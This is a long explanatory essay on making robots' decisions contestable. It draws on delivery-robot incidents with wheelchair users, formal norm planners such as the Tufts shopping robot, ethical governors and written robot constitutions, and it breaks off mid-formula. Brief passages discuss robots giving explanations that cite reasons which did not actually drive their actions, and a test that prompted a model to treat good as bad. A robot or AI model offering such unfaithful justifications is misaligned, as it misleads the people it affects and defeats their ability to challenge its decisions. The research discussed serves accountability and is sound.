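# Robots that give reasons people can challenge: contestable decision-making in human-robot interaction

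## What it means for a robot's decision to be open to challenge

Research on contestable decision-making in human-robot interaction concerns robots that can give reasons for what they do, and can change what they do when someone shows that a reason is bad. It draws on explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of computer systems understandable, and on contestable AI, which tries to let people dispute those outputs. Much of the work in both fields concerns decisions about loans, job applications or exam results. People may also need to dispute a robot's decisions, but someone who encounters a robot on the sidewalk may have only a few seconds to object.

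On 21 October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a University of Pittsburgh doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street on campus. On the far side, a knee-high Starship Technologies delivery robot had stopped in the curb cut, the ramp from the road to the sidewalk. The robot was still there when the walk signal ended and the traffic light turned green, with Ackerman still in the road. In *Lessons From My Standoff With an Autonomous Sidewalk Robot*, Ackerman (2019) recalls getting out by climbing the curb beside the ramp, which jolts painfully and could have left her stuck halfway.

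Ackerman could have told the robot to move, but "I need that ramp to get out of the road" would have been better because it gives a reason. To use that reason, the robot would have needed a way to take in the sentence, a record of why it had stopped there, a way to work out which part of the record she was disputing, and permission to act on a stranger's word. Ackerman saw no way to challenge the robot. In a Twitter post quoted in *Pitt suspends delivery robots after wheelchair user reports safety hazard* (Martines, 2019), she wrote, "There is nothing I can do in the moment."

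Her objection did have an effect through her posts. The university paused the trial within two hours of them, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). A Starship spokesman told the paper that the robots should wait behind the ramp, that a mapping error at that intersection had caused the problem, and that the company had updated the map. Ackerman spent hours the next day talking with the leaders of both institutions. Four days later the robots were back, with more people watching them.

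### The basic terms

A *reason* is a fact, goal or rule that counts for or against an action. If the robot had no safe signal to cross on, that would be a reason for it to wait. A wheelchair user in the road was a reason for it to wait somewhere else, although nothing in Starship's account suggests that the software considered her. Some reasons are *norms*, which are social, moral or legal rules about what must, may or must not be done, such as "don't block a ramp".

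An *explanation* is an account of what led the robot to act as it did, such as "My map marks this spot as the place to wait." It is *faithful* if it cites what actually determined the decision. A *justification* is an account of why the action was right or permitted, and it cites the norms the action served, such as "Robots must stay out of the road until they can cross safely." In Pittsburgh, a mapping error explains where the robot stood but does not justify its standing there. People usually request an explanation or a justification with a *contrastive question*, a question about why one thing happened and not another. Ackerman noticed that the robot was not crossing with the other pedestrians, so she might have asked, "Why are you sitting there and not crossing with everyone else?"

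Ackerman had not ordered anything from the robot, but she was still an *affected person*, meaning anyone the decision touches. Her objection was a *challenge*, and a decision has *contestability* if people can dispute it on stated grounds and get it reconsidered. When Starship accepted the challenge and changed the map, that was a *correction*, a change to the robot's facts, rules or priorities. An *override* makes the robot act on someone's authority, whether or not anyone has responded to its reasons. Over the summer, a human handler had usually walked several feet behind each robot and could presumably have pulled one off the ramp, but by October the robots were travelling alone. The correction came too late to help Ackerman. An override would have freed her, but the map would still have been wrong for the next wheelchair user.

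In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for robots that refuse orders. They argue that a user need only show authority and accept liability to override a refusal based on safety or efficiency, while a dispute about a norm calls for a dialogue. Both rest on *answerability*, which is being properly subject to the demand to give reasons for one's conduct and to respond to criticism of those reasons. In the Pittsburgh case, only the company and the university gave reasons and responded to criticism.

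### Causes, purposes and norms

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, use the Pittsburgh case to discuss what a robot's account of itself has to contain. People can demand to know how the robot came to act on its decision (causes), what goals or tasks the action pursued (purposes), and which social constraints the system took into account (norms). Ackerman, stuck in the road, could have learned from the cause whether the robot had detected her, and from its purpose what it was likely to do next and so whether to wait for it. She could have learned from the norms whether keeping ramps clear figured in its decisions at all.

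Their other street example is a robot near Los Angeles that patrolled a public boardwalk and advised people not to litter. When a fight broke out, a bystander pushed its buttons to call the police, but the buttons did not do that, and the robot continued its patrol. Arnold and colleagues suggest that the robot might have answered "Why won't you call the police?" by stating its role, the rules it operates under, and the fact that only an authorised city official could redirect it. This answer would not have stopped the fight, but the bystander would at least have known to look for help elsewhere.

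All three parts have to be true of the machine. If a norm does not guide the system's choices, Arnold and colleagues write, an explanation that cites it becomes "crass and manipulative". Suppose the Starship robot played a recorded message about keeping pedestrians safe, but stopped where it did because of a waiting point on a map. The message would mislead Ackerman, and winning an argument about pedestrian safety would not change where the robot stopped.

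The requirement is demanding. It favours robots that store their norms explicitly over robots that have only learned to behave well. One might object that a designer who trains a robot to avoid ramps has applied the norm without storing it in the robot. Arnold and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by asking that any appeal to a norm make clear whether the system itself represents the norm or a designer is ascribing it from outside. That seems a fair minimum. Their argument is conceptual, however, and experiments would be needed to show how often people on a sidewalk would notice or mind the difference.

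A norm that really is built into a robot can still produce the wrong behavior. In September 2025, a Serve Robotics delivery robot in West Hollywood repeatedly moved into the path of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and was riding a mobility scooter, and then stopped abruptly, so that he ran into it. According to the company's explanation in the Los Angeles Times' *Viral collision of delivery robot and man in mobility scooter* (2025), a system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and yielding to them had instead made the robot get in his way. If the robot had said "I was trying to give way to you," it would have described its purpose accurately, but Chaney would still have had good grounds to object.

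Authors use the word "justification" in quite different ways. Arnold and colleagues distinguish their normative explanations from justifications because they worry that talk of justification invites rationalising after the fact. Slavkovik and colleagues ask more of a justification than of an explanation, since it must show why another decision would not have been possible. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) use the word for the norms and values that guide a system's deployment, and they want designers to present these in a way that invites opposition. This last condition matters most for contestability, because a justification can inform people of a decision without giving them room to reply.

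### Narrow and broad contestability

How much a robot needs before its decisions count as contestable depends on the definition. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) deliberately define contestability narrowly, as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. Revoking includes reviewing, correcting or rerunning the decision. The definition concerns one layperson and one past decision, which they assume to be fully automated. They also distinguish between information that is enough to start a review, which meets the triggering standard, and information that is enough to reverse the decision, which meets the overturn standard. Their definition requires only the triggering standard. For example, an objection might be enough to make a robot check its cameras but not enough to make it move.

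*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) defines the term far more broadly. A contestable system, in this definition, stays responsive to human intervention throughout its life, including during its design, within a "procedural relationship" between the people it decides about and the humans who control it. Following earlier work by Sarra, the paper treats contesting as more than voicing an opinion, since the affected person argues against the substance of the decision and someone has to argue back.

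By the narrow definition, Ackerman lacked very little. She could see the robot on the ramp, which gave her a strong basis for a demand, but she had nowhere to take it. Huang and Grote allow for this by writing "as a basis", because contesting also depends on background conditions such as legal guardrails. By the broad definition, Pittsburgh had started on contestability before the robots arrived, though this did not stop one from blocking the ramp. Martines reports that the city made Starship meet a local accessibility programme before it would issue permits.

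Huang and Grote object that the broad definition combines two questions that call for different information: whether anyone should use a system at all, and whether the system got one person's case right. That is a good reason to separate the questions in theory, but actual disputes often involve both. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 real cases and found that a dispute may begin with a concrete harm, such as an unfair decision, but typically widens to include the system's design and the organisation behind it. Their cases come from public sources, which probably over-represent disputes that grew.

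Neither definition fully covers a person challenging a robot while it is acting. Huang and Grote are concerned with a decision already made, and Alfrink and colleagues have people take their challenge to human controllers. A robot waiting on a ramp is still carrying out its decision, and the useful challenge for the person in front of it is one that takes effect before the robot has finished. Some roboticists have considered this kind of challenge. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a robot that settles conflicting preferences over whether to repeat a care recipient's tests. The paper predicts that users will challenge such decisions and proposes, as future work, that the robot explain itself and accept new arguments or corrections. The robot in the study did not explain its choices.

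### Contesting a decision and working around it

A person who faces a bad decision can also leave it unchallenged and ask how to get a different result next time, which the literature calls *recourse*. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which takes the decision to be valid, from contestation, which presumes that it may be wrong.

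Heather Tomko, another wheelchair user at the university, told Martines that if she meets a robot she can't get around, her only solution is to stop, turn back and find another place to cross. She was describing recourse, though she didn't use the word. A robot could help by telling her "The next corner has a free ramp", and she might welcome that, but she would still have to do all the work. Ackerman objected to exactly this, arguing that the burden of change should not rest on the bystander.

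The two also need different information. Huang and Grote discuss counterfactual explanations, which describe what change to the input would have changed the output. A rejected job applicant can act on learning that one more internship would have got her an interview. If she learns that she would have got the interview had she been white, she has grounds to contest the decision, but nothing about herself she could change. In Pittsburgh, testing whether the wheelchair changed the decision would probably have revealed no effect. If the map fixed the waiting point, the robot would have stopped there whether Ackerman was in a wheelchair or on foot. The problem was that its decision didn't depend on this difference when it should have.

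Freiesleben and colleagues have a place for that. Write x for the facts a system uses, as they truly are, and x̃ for the facts on record. Let d(x) be the decision that the decision-maker's own standards support on the true facts, and d̂(x̃) the decision actually made. The decision is open to challenge on the evidence, in their terms "epistemically contestable", when

d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x).

One way to establish this is to prove that the record is wrong and that the correct facts would have produced a different decision, assuming that the decision rule itself is sound. In Starship's story, the map (x̃) was wrong about the corner. The true layout (x) included a ramp where the robot waited, and the company's own rule, applied to that layout, would have put the robot behind the ramp. "Neglected overruling evidence", a relevant fact that the system never took as input, supports a stronger challenge, which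 Freiesleben and colleagues call normative: the decision gets the case itself wrong, even if it was right on the facts the system used. A person in the road who needs the ramp would be such a fact even if the map were perfect. Both kinds of challenge hold decision-makers to standards they already accept. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside challenges to the standards themselves, though someone facing a robot may well want to make one.

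### What a challenge can be about

If the robot could state its reasoning in full, a person could challenge each part of it. The robot might say, "This is level sidewalk. Robots wait on level sidewalk until they have a signal. Waiting for the signal comes before making room for others. So I wait here, and only my operator can tell me otherwise."

- The facts assumed: "There's a ramp under your wheels."
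- The rule: "Nothing should park at a crossing, signal or no signal."
- The rule's ranking against other rules: "Getting me out of traffic comes before waiting your turn."
- The rule's application to this case: "That's fine for an empty corner. This one has me in front of it."
- The speaker's standing: "I'm not your operator, but I'm the one in the road, so what I tell you has to count."

It matters which of these a challenge targets, because a reply about a different one can sound like agreement without resolving the challenge. Starship's 2019 reply addressed the facts at one intersection and promised a review of the others. But Ackerman was already questioning the rule when she told The Pitt News that she did not know whether a robot could wait anywhere to cross without causing this kind of problem. Arnold and colleagues' description of the incident also suggests a problem with the rule,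 since they write that the designers had the robot wait in the curb cut until the crossing light changed. Alisa Grishman, who founded a local access group, told Martines of being stuck behind a Starship robot idling in a curb cut for three light cycles. That may have been the same badly mapped corner, but nobody on the street could have known, which is a practical reason for robots to explain their decisions faithfully.

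Standing is the easiest item to overlook because people often confuse the right to object with the authority to command. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a user should not be able to override a refusal that protects nearby workers, because the workers cannot consent to the risk in the way the operator can. By the same reasoning, a bystander with no authority to command a robot can still have standing to object that it is endangering her.

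In *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, Aijaz proposes a different list of five grounds for contesting AI systems that make moral decisions, or are at least claimed to. Ethical grounds cover bad consequences, violated duties and breached principles. Epistemological grounds cover inaccurate, missing or superfluous information. Explainable grounds apply when the system cannot explain what it did, and empirical grounds apply when the information was right but the result was still wrong. Evaluative grounds apply when people have no way to give feedback, intervene or override. In one of Aijaz's examples, a robot vacuum cleaner with a moral module mistakes a pet turtle for a pest and injures it. The owner can contest the harm (ethical), the misidentification (epistemological) and the machine's inability to explain itself (explainable).

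The two lists overlap by about half. Epistemological grounds match a challenge to the facts, ethical grounds cover both the rule and its ranking, and empirical grounds come close to a challenge to the rule's application. The explainable and evaluative grounds match none of the five targets, because they are complaints that the means of making a challenge are missing. Ackerman could have raised both. Aijaz has no ground that corresponds to standing, probably because the framework is meant for a third party building a case against a product, with a checklist and a rating of how far the harm spreads, and such a party does not need the machine to recognise it. The list of targets is more useful for a remark made to a robot on the spot, while Aijaz's is probably better for a later complaint to the manufacturer, though the paper supports it only with illustrative cases.

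Pi and colleagues found that people contest an AI system's outputs and design, and also the setting where it is used, the infrastructure behind it, and the practices of the organisation using it. Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor in Philadelphia, spent months blocking delivery robots because she thinks they have no place on sidewalks, and police eventually arrested her for it, according to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*. Correcting a robot's map or priorities would not meet her objection. It is a matter for legislators, who in Pennsylvania have classed the machines as pedestrians.

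### What is different about robots

When someone disputes a loan refusal, the lender can sensibly leave the file as it is while a person reviews the objection. A robot has no such neutral state, because it takes up space even when it is stopped. Serve described the full stop that Chaney ran into as the robot's fail-safe state, and the Starship robot caused harm by sitting still. If a robot stays still on a ramp until someone has reviewed an objection, it may be continuing the behavior the person objected to.

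People may also have little time to challenge a robot's decision. Arnold and colleagues point out that a person on a street cannot wait for a thorough audit of the system, but deserves more than a slogan. Ackerman had only the time left on a walk signal. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026) reports that Li Gordon-Washington had no warning before a delivery robot bumped into her from behind on a Philadelphia street. Aijaz concedes that high-stakes settings do not always allow immediate contestation, and that it usually comes once a product is in use.

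A loan applicant has chosen to apply and has a file and an institution to write to, but bystanders on a sidewalk have agreed to nothing. Even the city council in Glendale, California, had not agreed to the robots there; "no one asked us for permission", a councillor says in MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) cites earlier research with people with motor disabilities that records an experience like Ackerman's, in which delivery robots blocked a curb cut and kept a wheelchair user from getting off the street. Bystanders also may not know what a robot is for or be able to hear it. Girma (2020), a Deafblind lawyer, met one while walking with her guide dog and hoped it would detect a pedestrian and roll away. It stayed put, and a spoken reason would have been no use to her.

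## Storing the robot's reasons so that it can cite them

A robot can explain why it is waiting on a ramp only if its software stores the reason in some form. Designers can write down the robot's goals and rules, which it can then use to choose its actions and also turn into sentences. Or they can train the robot until it behaves well, but then what it has learned about ramps is stored in a huge set of numbers that nobody can read as a rule. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, argue for writing norms down because people who face blame justify themselves by citing norms, and a robot can do the same only if its software stores the norms explicitly and can inspect them.

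### The shopping robot

The fullest example is a simulated shopping robot from Kasenberg and Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts University. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which the robot's owner wants a pair of glasses and a watch from a shop, but the robot can afford only one. The robot can pick items up, put them down, buy what it is holding, and leave the shop with or without paying. One rule forbids it from leaving with unpaid goods, and another tells it to leave with as many of the wanted items as possible. It can't fully satisfy both rules, so it needs a way to decide which matters more.

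Both rules concern a whole shopping trip. Ordinary logic can express that the robot is holding the watch at one moment, but "never shoplift" applies at every moment, and "bring the watch" can be fulfilled at any moment. The Tufts group therefore uses linear temporal logic, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It treats a trip as a sequence of steps and adds operators for time, including G ("always") and F ("eventually"). G means that a statement holds now and at every later step, and F means that it holds now or at some later step. Suppose the robot picks up the glasses, buys them and leaves. At the start of the trip, "eventually holding the glasses" is true, because the robot will be holding them one step later. "Always holding the glasses" is false, because the robot starts empty-handed.

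With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", and x for any item on sale, the two rules are:

G¬(leftStore ∧ holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x))

F(leftStore ∧ holding(x))

The first requires that the robot never be outside the shop holding an item it hasn't bought, and the second requires that it be outside holding the item at some point.

The group's own extension of the logic, *violation enumeration language*, tests a rule on each item separately. The *violation cost* of a trip is the number of items for which the rule fails, so a robot that can't bring everything still does better by bringing something. If the second rule applied to all the items at once, it would fail as soon as the robot left the watch behind, and leaving the glasses behind too would make things no worse.

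Each rule also has a priority and a weight. Weights work as exchange rates between rules of the same priority: the planner multiplies each violation count by the rule's weight and adds up the results. Rules of different priority don't trade at all, and the robot will accept any number of low-priority violations to avoid a single high-priority one. Arnold and colleagues give the example of a rule against killing people and a rule against forgetting a new acquaintance's name, where no number of forgotten names could justify a killing. In the shop, the rule against shoplifting has priority 1, the rule about bringing things home has priority 0, and both have weight 1. Three possible trips then have these costs:

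| Trip | Items taken without paying (high priority) | Wanted items not brought home (low priority) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Take both, pay only for the watch, and leave | 1 | 0 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |

The planner compares the high-priority column first, so it rejects the second trip, (1, 0), even though that trip would get the owner everything. It then uses the low-priority column to decide between (0, 1) and (0, 2), and chooses (0, 1), buying one item. Buying the watch instead of the glasses would also give (0, 1). The robot therefore has no reason to prefer the glasses, and to answer "Why the glasses?" honestly, it would have to say so.

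If the two rules had equal priority, the first two trips would tie at a total cost of 1, and the robot would have no reason not to steal. Doubling the weight on shoplifting would break the tie in this shop. But *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) points out that a weight works like a priority only if it exceeds the combined weight of everything less important, and a designer may not know how many objects the robot will meet. With a weight of 10 against theft, a robot would still steal a shopping trolley if that let it carry home eleven more items. Strict priorities have the opposite weakness. If fetching the owner's heart medicine is ranked as a low-priority errand, the robot will go home without it rather than take a paper bag it hasn't paid for.

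The laboratory's earlier robot, a simulated vacuum cleaner, relied on weights alone, but one of its decisions depended on how its planner discounted future penalties. In one of Kasenberg and Scheutz's scenarios, the robot finds broken glass while a person in the next room is on the phone. The weights are 40,000 for letting a person get hurt, 200 for damaging itself, 5 for interrupting someone, and 1 for each time step that a room stays dirty. Warning the person and leaving the glass there forever has a total penalty of 103.96, while vacuuming it up has a penalty of 200, so the robot gives the warning and never cleans up the glass. An endless mess adds only 100 because the planner counts each step's penalty at 99% of the one before. By the same arithmetic, at 99.5% the total would be about 204, and the robot would clean up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz call this kind of discounting debatable,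 but a person who asked the robot for its norms and their weights wouldn't learn about it.

### Keeping track of rules over time

While planning, the software has to track each rule's status at every step, so it turns each rule into a small *finite state machine*, which is a set of states with transitions between them. The machine for "eventually leave with the watch" starts in "not yet" and moves to "done" if the robot gets outside with the watch. The machine for the shoplifting rule starts in "kept" and moves permanently to "broken" if the robot gets outside with something it hasn't paid for.

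The planner then combines every possible situation in the shop with every setting of the machines. One combined state might be "holding the glasses, glasses paid for, nothing stolen, nothing brought home yet". This state contains all the history that the rules depend on, so the planner can choose the next action without looking further back. It scores a move to "done" as a gain and a move to "broken" as a loss, then finds the action in each combined state that leads to the best total, comparing priorities first. It does this by value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, until the values settle.

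The machines allow rules that depend on the past, such as "once someone has told you to keep away, keep away until they call you back." Arnold and colleagues count this as an advantage over ordinary reward functions, which score only the current state and action unless a designer adds memory by hand. The method only handles rules for which a finite number of steps is enough to show that the robot has broken a prohibition or achieved a goal, so it excludes a rule like "keep returning to the shop forever."

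Since the robot chooses by the same rules that it reports, its owner can dispute most parts of the decision. She can reject the rule about bringing home as much as possible, or argue that her medicine should rank higher. She can also dispute how a rule applies, for example by arguing that taking a free sample isn't theft even though nobody bought it. She can dispute a fact too ("I paid for the watch by phone yesterday"), but the robot handles this less well, because its planner assumes perfect information about the shop and keeps no evidence for its beliefs. The robot has no record of her standing, because a rule consists only of a formula, a priority and a weight, with no entry for who set it or whose objection counts.

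### Reasons that other reasons can defeat

The shopping robot treats its rules as demands, and it breaks one when it leaves the watch behind. A rule can also be a *defeasible* reason, one that counts unless a stronger reason defeats it. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher John Horty's logic of such reasons. In the paper's grid world, a software agent carries a package across a narrow bridge where people wander. If the agent steps onto someone's square, it pushes that person into the water, and anyone in the water drowns unless the agent pulls them out.

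The agent has two rules. If a person is on the bridge, it should wait, and if a person is drowning, it should rescue them. The second rule ranks higher. Suppose that someone is drowning and someone else is standing on the bridge, blocking the way. Both rules become active, but the agent's background information includes the fact that it can't both wait and rescue. The rescue rule contradicts the waiting rule and outranks it, so the waiting rule is defeated and the agent ought to rescue the drowning person. The waiting rule is still stored and will apply again once nobody is drowning.

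The person on the bridge has a reason to dispute that ranking, because they are about to end up in the water. A bystander might instead dispute the background information ("You can reach her from the bank"). If the bystander were right, there would be no conflict and both rules would bind. If neither rule ranked higher, the logic would allow two consistent answers and the agent would pick one at random. A faithful explanation would again have to include that random choice.

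A policy trained by reward to deliver the package quickly chooses the agent's route, and these rules act as a *shield* that removes any action conflicting with the agent's current duties. The agent could therefore cite a reason for stopping at the bridge but not for going east before going south. Baum and colleagues also distinguish internal justification, by the reasons the agent has, from external justification, by the reasons there actually are. When a robot explains itself faithfully and someone still objects, the objection is usually that the robot's reasons differ from the reasons there actually are. The 2024 paper is a formal proposal and leaves testing to future work. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) develops the proposal further, with feedback that can add a reason or reverse a ranking.

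HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), a software library for robots designed by Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel, tests actions against general ethical principles. It uses a model of the situation that includes the available actions, what each would cause, how good or bad those effects are, and which of them the robot intends. A utilitarian principle permits only actions with the best overall outcome. The principle of double effect can permit a harmful action, but only if the harm is neither the aim nor a means to it and the good outweighs the harm. People can challenge the predicted effects, the values attached to them, or the choice of principle. Challenging the principle is a fundamental objection because one principle can permit an action that another forbids, even when the facts are the same.

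### Roles, and what the rules refer to

A robot can have a sensible rule and still apply it to the wrong person or thing. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) separates rules from the people and things they apply to. An *institution* is an abstract set of roles, actions, objects and norms, such as "a buyer must pay a seller", written as must((buyer, pay, seller)). A *grounding* links these terms to actual people, robots, behaviors and things. When children play football in a meadow, for instance, two trees become the goalposts and a boy named Tom becomes the goalkeeper. The same institution could govern a match between robots under a different grounding.

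In these terms, Starship's account of the Pittsburgh incident describes a grounding error. The robot was right to wait in a waiting place, but the map had wrongly marked a ramp as one. A wheelchair user could accept the norm and dispute only the grounding, which would be quicker for someone stopped in the middle of a road.

With roles, the robot can also store a person's standing, and someone can correct it by saying, "I'm not a visitor, I'm the nurse in charge here." But Tomic and colleagues allow each agent only one role, so the robot can't record that a nurse visiting her own father on the ward is both staff and family. Their definition of an institution also includes no ranking of norms. When two "musts" conflict, a person can dispute either of them, but there is no stored priority to challenge.

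### Finding a reason after the decision

The systems described so far use their stored reasons when making decisions. An *ethical governor* is a separate component that checks what another system proposes to do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an early one for armed military robots, to block uses of force that would break the laws of war. Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020), in *Reasonable Machines*, extend the idea to AI systems in general. In their design, a trained "black box" proposes an action, and a logic-based governor searches an encoded body of law and ethics for reasons that would justify it. They compare this to people, who, according to some moral psychologists, act on intuition and find their reasons afterwards. They argue that society can accept this as long as the reasons meet its standards. *Reasonable Machines* is a manifesto for a research programme and reports no working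 robot.

Arnold and colleagues reject reasons constructed after the fact, at least for robots that share space with people. The strength of their objection depends on what happens when a reason fails. Suppose a trained controller stops a robot on a ramp, the governor justifies this with "Robots may wait anywhere on the sidewalk", and a wheelchair user shows that the rule has an exception for ramps. A governor that can block actions must now find another justification or make the robot move. Its first reason didn't cause the robot to stop, but whether the robot could stay there depended on it. Benzmüller and Lomfeld also consider a second neural network that learns to produce acceptable reasons for the first one's output. If that network can't block actions, it can produce a new reason for every objection while the robot stays on the ramp.

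A governor therefore lets people challenge the encoded rules and how it applies them. People can challenge a fact only if the governor receives it, and the controller may have acted on facts that the governor did not receive.

### Trained controllers and written constitutions

A robot whose behavior comes entirely from training exposes none of the five targets directly. People can complain about what it did, and engineers can retrain it, but it stores no rule or ranking that anyone can point to. Designers can add a reward for good moral behavior, but Baum and colleagues object that this assumes moral quality can be measured, and that the resulting actions still lack a justification.

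Newer controllers built on language models do produce text that people can read. Google's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, includes one model that turns what a robot sees and hears into motor commands and another that plans jobs with several steps, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. In Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the planning model directs a Boston Dynamics Spot robot to fetch a snack. Google DeepMind presents thinking before acting as a way to make its robots' decisions more transparent in natural language. A person could dispute a written step such as "wait at the corner". But if a separate model generates the movements, the written plan may not include the reason the robot stopped on the ramp rather than beside it.

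Some researchers therefore give such models written rules. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) put rules in plain English at the start of a model's prompt and call them a *constitution*. In 2009, roboticists had dismissed the idea of building Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine because those laws are also in English. In one test of a constitution, the model plays a robot chef that is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. It answers that this would violate the constitution because of the fire hazard, proposes turning off the stove first, and cites the rule about hazards involving fire or electricity. With the best constitution, the model's judgements about which instructions were undesirable matched human judgements 84.3% of the time. Sermanet and colleagues offer their constitutions for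 research only.

It is harder to tell whether the cited rule determined the verdict. The model's training had probably already taught it not to leave a stove on, so someone would have to delete the rule and ask again to find out whether it made a difference. There is some evidence that the text as a whole matters. When Sermanet and colleagues told a model to treat good as bad but to keep to its constitution, long and detailed constitutions withstood this better than short ones. But experience with language models outside robotics is a reason for caution. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes a document that shapes its model Claude through training, and acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it. In Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic's in-house think tank declines to claim that Claude always follows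 a provision because it is in the constitution.

A constitution mainly helps a person with an objection because she can read it and propose a different wording. She can also dispute the model's description of the scene and its account of how a rule applies. The text ranks priorities only in places, as in a generated rule that puts other people's safety above the robot's goals. Standing gets little attention. Another generated rule requires the robot to work with humans and follow instructions, but it doesn't distinguish an operator from a passer-by.

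Long lists of rules also raise the question of which ones the robot considered. The robot planner in *Refusals That Bend* (2026) receives 63 numbered rules with every request. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) instead describes a small model that selects the relevant rules from a store of written safety rules before planning begins. A robot built this way could report which rules it selected, and a person could object that it had left out a relevant one, such as a rule about ramps.

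### The problem of scale

The main objection to explicit rules is that nobody can write enough of them for a street or a home. Even Kasenberg and Scheutz think it infeasible to give a robot every relevant norm in advance. Sermanet and colleagues similarly object that an earlier hand-written robot constitution couldn't cover rare dangers. One of their machine-generated rules forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being, which few designers of household robots would have thought to prohibit.

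Another problem with the Tufts planner is that its running time grows exponentially with the number of rules, as Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge. Each new rule adds a machine, and if each machine has two states, twenty rules can multiply the number of combined states by more than a million. In a conference poster on the same work, Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz call the planner "impractical for nontrivial domains".

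One response is to let software write the rules. Sermanet and colleagues generate theirs from altered photographs of homes and offices, then have a language model invent a case that a rule handles badly, amend the rule to cover it, and repeat. For example, a surgical robot that follows Asimov's first law literally might refuse to cut a patient, so the amended law requires it to minimise harm. Such amendments raised one constitution's agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* adds new rules when an inspecting model finds a hazard that the existing rules don't cover. In some workplaces people have already written the rules, and *LabGuard* (2026) turns a laboratory's rules into checks that run while the robot works.

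Generated rules improve coverage, but they can be hard to challenge. Sermanet and colleagues found that their rules tended to be quite general and verbose after ten rounds of amendment. A robot could cite "prioritise human safety" both for stopping on a ramp and for getting off it, so a wheelchair user who heard that reason would learn almost nothing about what to dispute.

Defenders of explicit rules reply that a robot can't faithfully cite a reason it never represented. Arnold and colleagues cite a related argument by Robbins that people use black-box systems precisely where they can't specify the criteria in advance. A black box therefore shouldn't make decisions for which some criteria are too important to lose.

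This reply is convincing for the considerations that people will hold a robot to, such as keeping ramps clear or not touching anyone without warning. It is no reason to write rules for how a robot shifts its weight or swings its arm, and Arnold and colleagues agree that a robot needn't explain every small turn it makes in a hallway. Baum and colleagues divide the work roughly this way by combining a trained policy with an explicit shield. It is hard to know in advance which considerations will matter. A designer who writes explicit rules may still forget wheelchair users, but an access group could read the rules before the robots arrive and notice that none of them covers ramps. With a trained controller, the group would have to put a robot at a ramp and watch what it does.

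## Answering "why did you do that?" from the decision itself

The shopping robot comes home with the glasses but not the watch, and its owner asks why it didn't leave the shop with everything. The robot already has its rules, their priorities and a model of the shop, so it can plan the trip again with the added condition that it leaves with everything, then compare the new plan with what it did. The Tufts group uses this comparison to answer "why" questions.

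### The three-case procedure

Every "why" question assumes that something is true of the robot's behavior. Call this assumption ψ (psi). In the owner's question, ψ is the statement that at least one item never left the shop in the robot's hands. Arnold and colleagues describe three cases, which the software checks in order:

1. If ψ is false of the actual trip, the robot rejects the premise. To "Why didn't you buy anything?" it answers, "I bought the glasses."
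2. If ψ is true and no possible trip would have made it false, the robot reports that it had no alternative. To "Why didn't you buy everything?" it answers that buying everything was impossible.
3. If some other trip would have made ψ false, the software finds the best such trip by the robot's own rules and compares the rules that each trip breaks.

The owner's question falls under the third case, because the robot could have left with everything by stealing. It could have taken both items without paying, which breaks the shoplifting rule twice, or paid for one and stolen the other, which breaks the rule once. The software compares the robot's decision with the single theft, because the procedure always uses the best alternative. A comparison with the double theft would have made the decision look better than it should.

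The robot first answers briefly that it could have left with everything, but only by breaking more important rules. If the owner asks how, it describes picking up both items, buying the watch and leaving. If she asks which rules it would have broken, it says it would have left with glasses it hadn't bought. If she asks why that would have been worse, it answers that taking the unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch. The software keeps the comparison in memory until she asks a new "why" question, so the follow-ups require no new planning.

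After the last answer, the owner can challenge the decision because she has heard both rules, how each applied to the two trips, and which ranked higher. If she asks why the robot bought the glasses, it also says that it could have bought the watch instead without breaking more important rules.

She learns much less in the second case. The robot can tell her that buying everything was impossible, but Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that it can't work out why. She would have to guess that money was the obstacle before she could reply that the shop takes credit.

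The procedure also never produces an admission of error. Write τ for the actual trip, τ′ for the best alternative, and let "cost" compare high-priority violations first. Then

cost(τ) ≤ cost(τ′)

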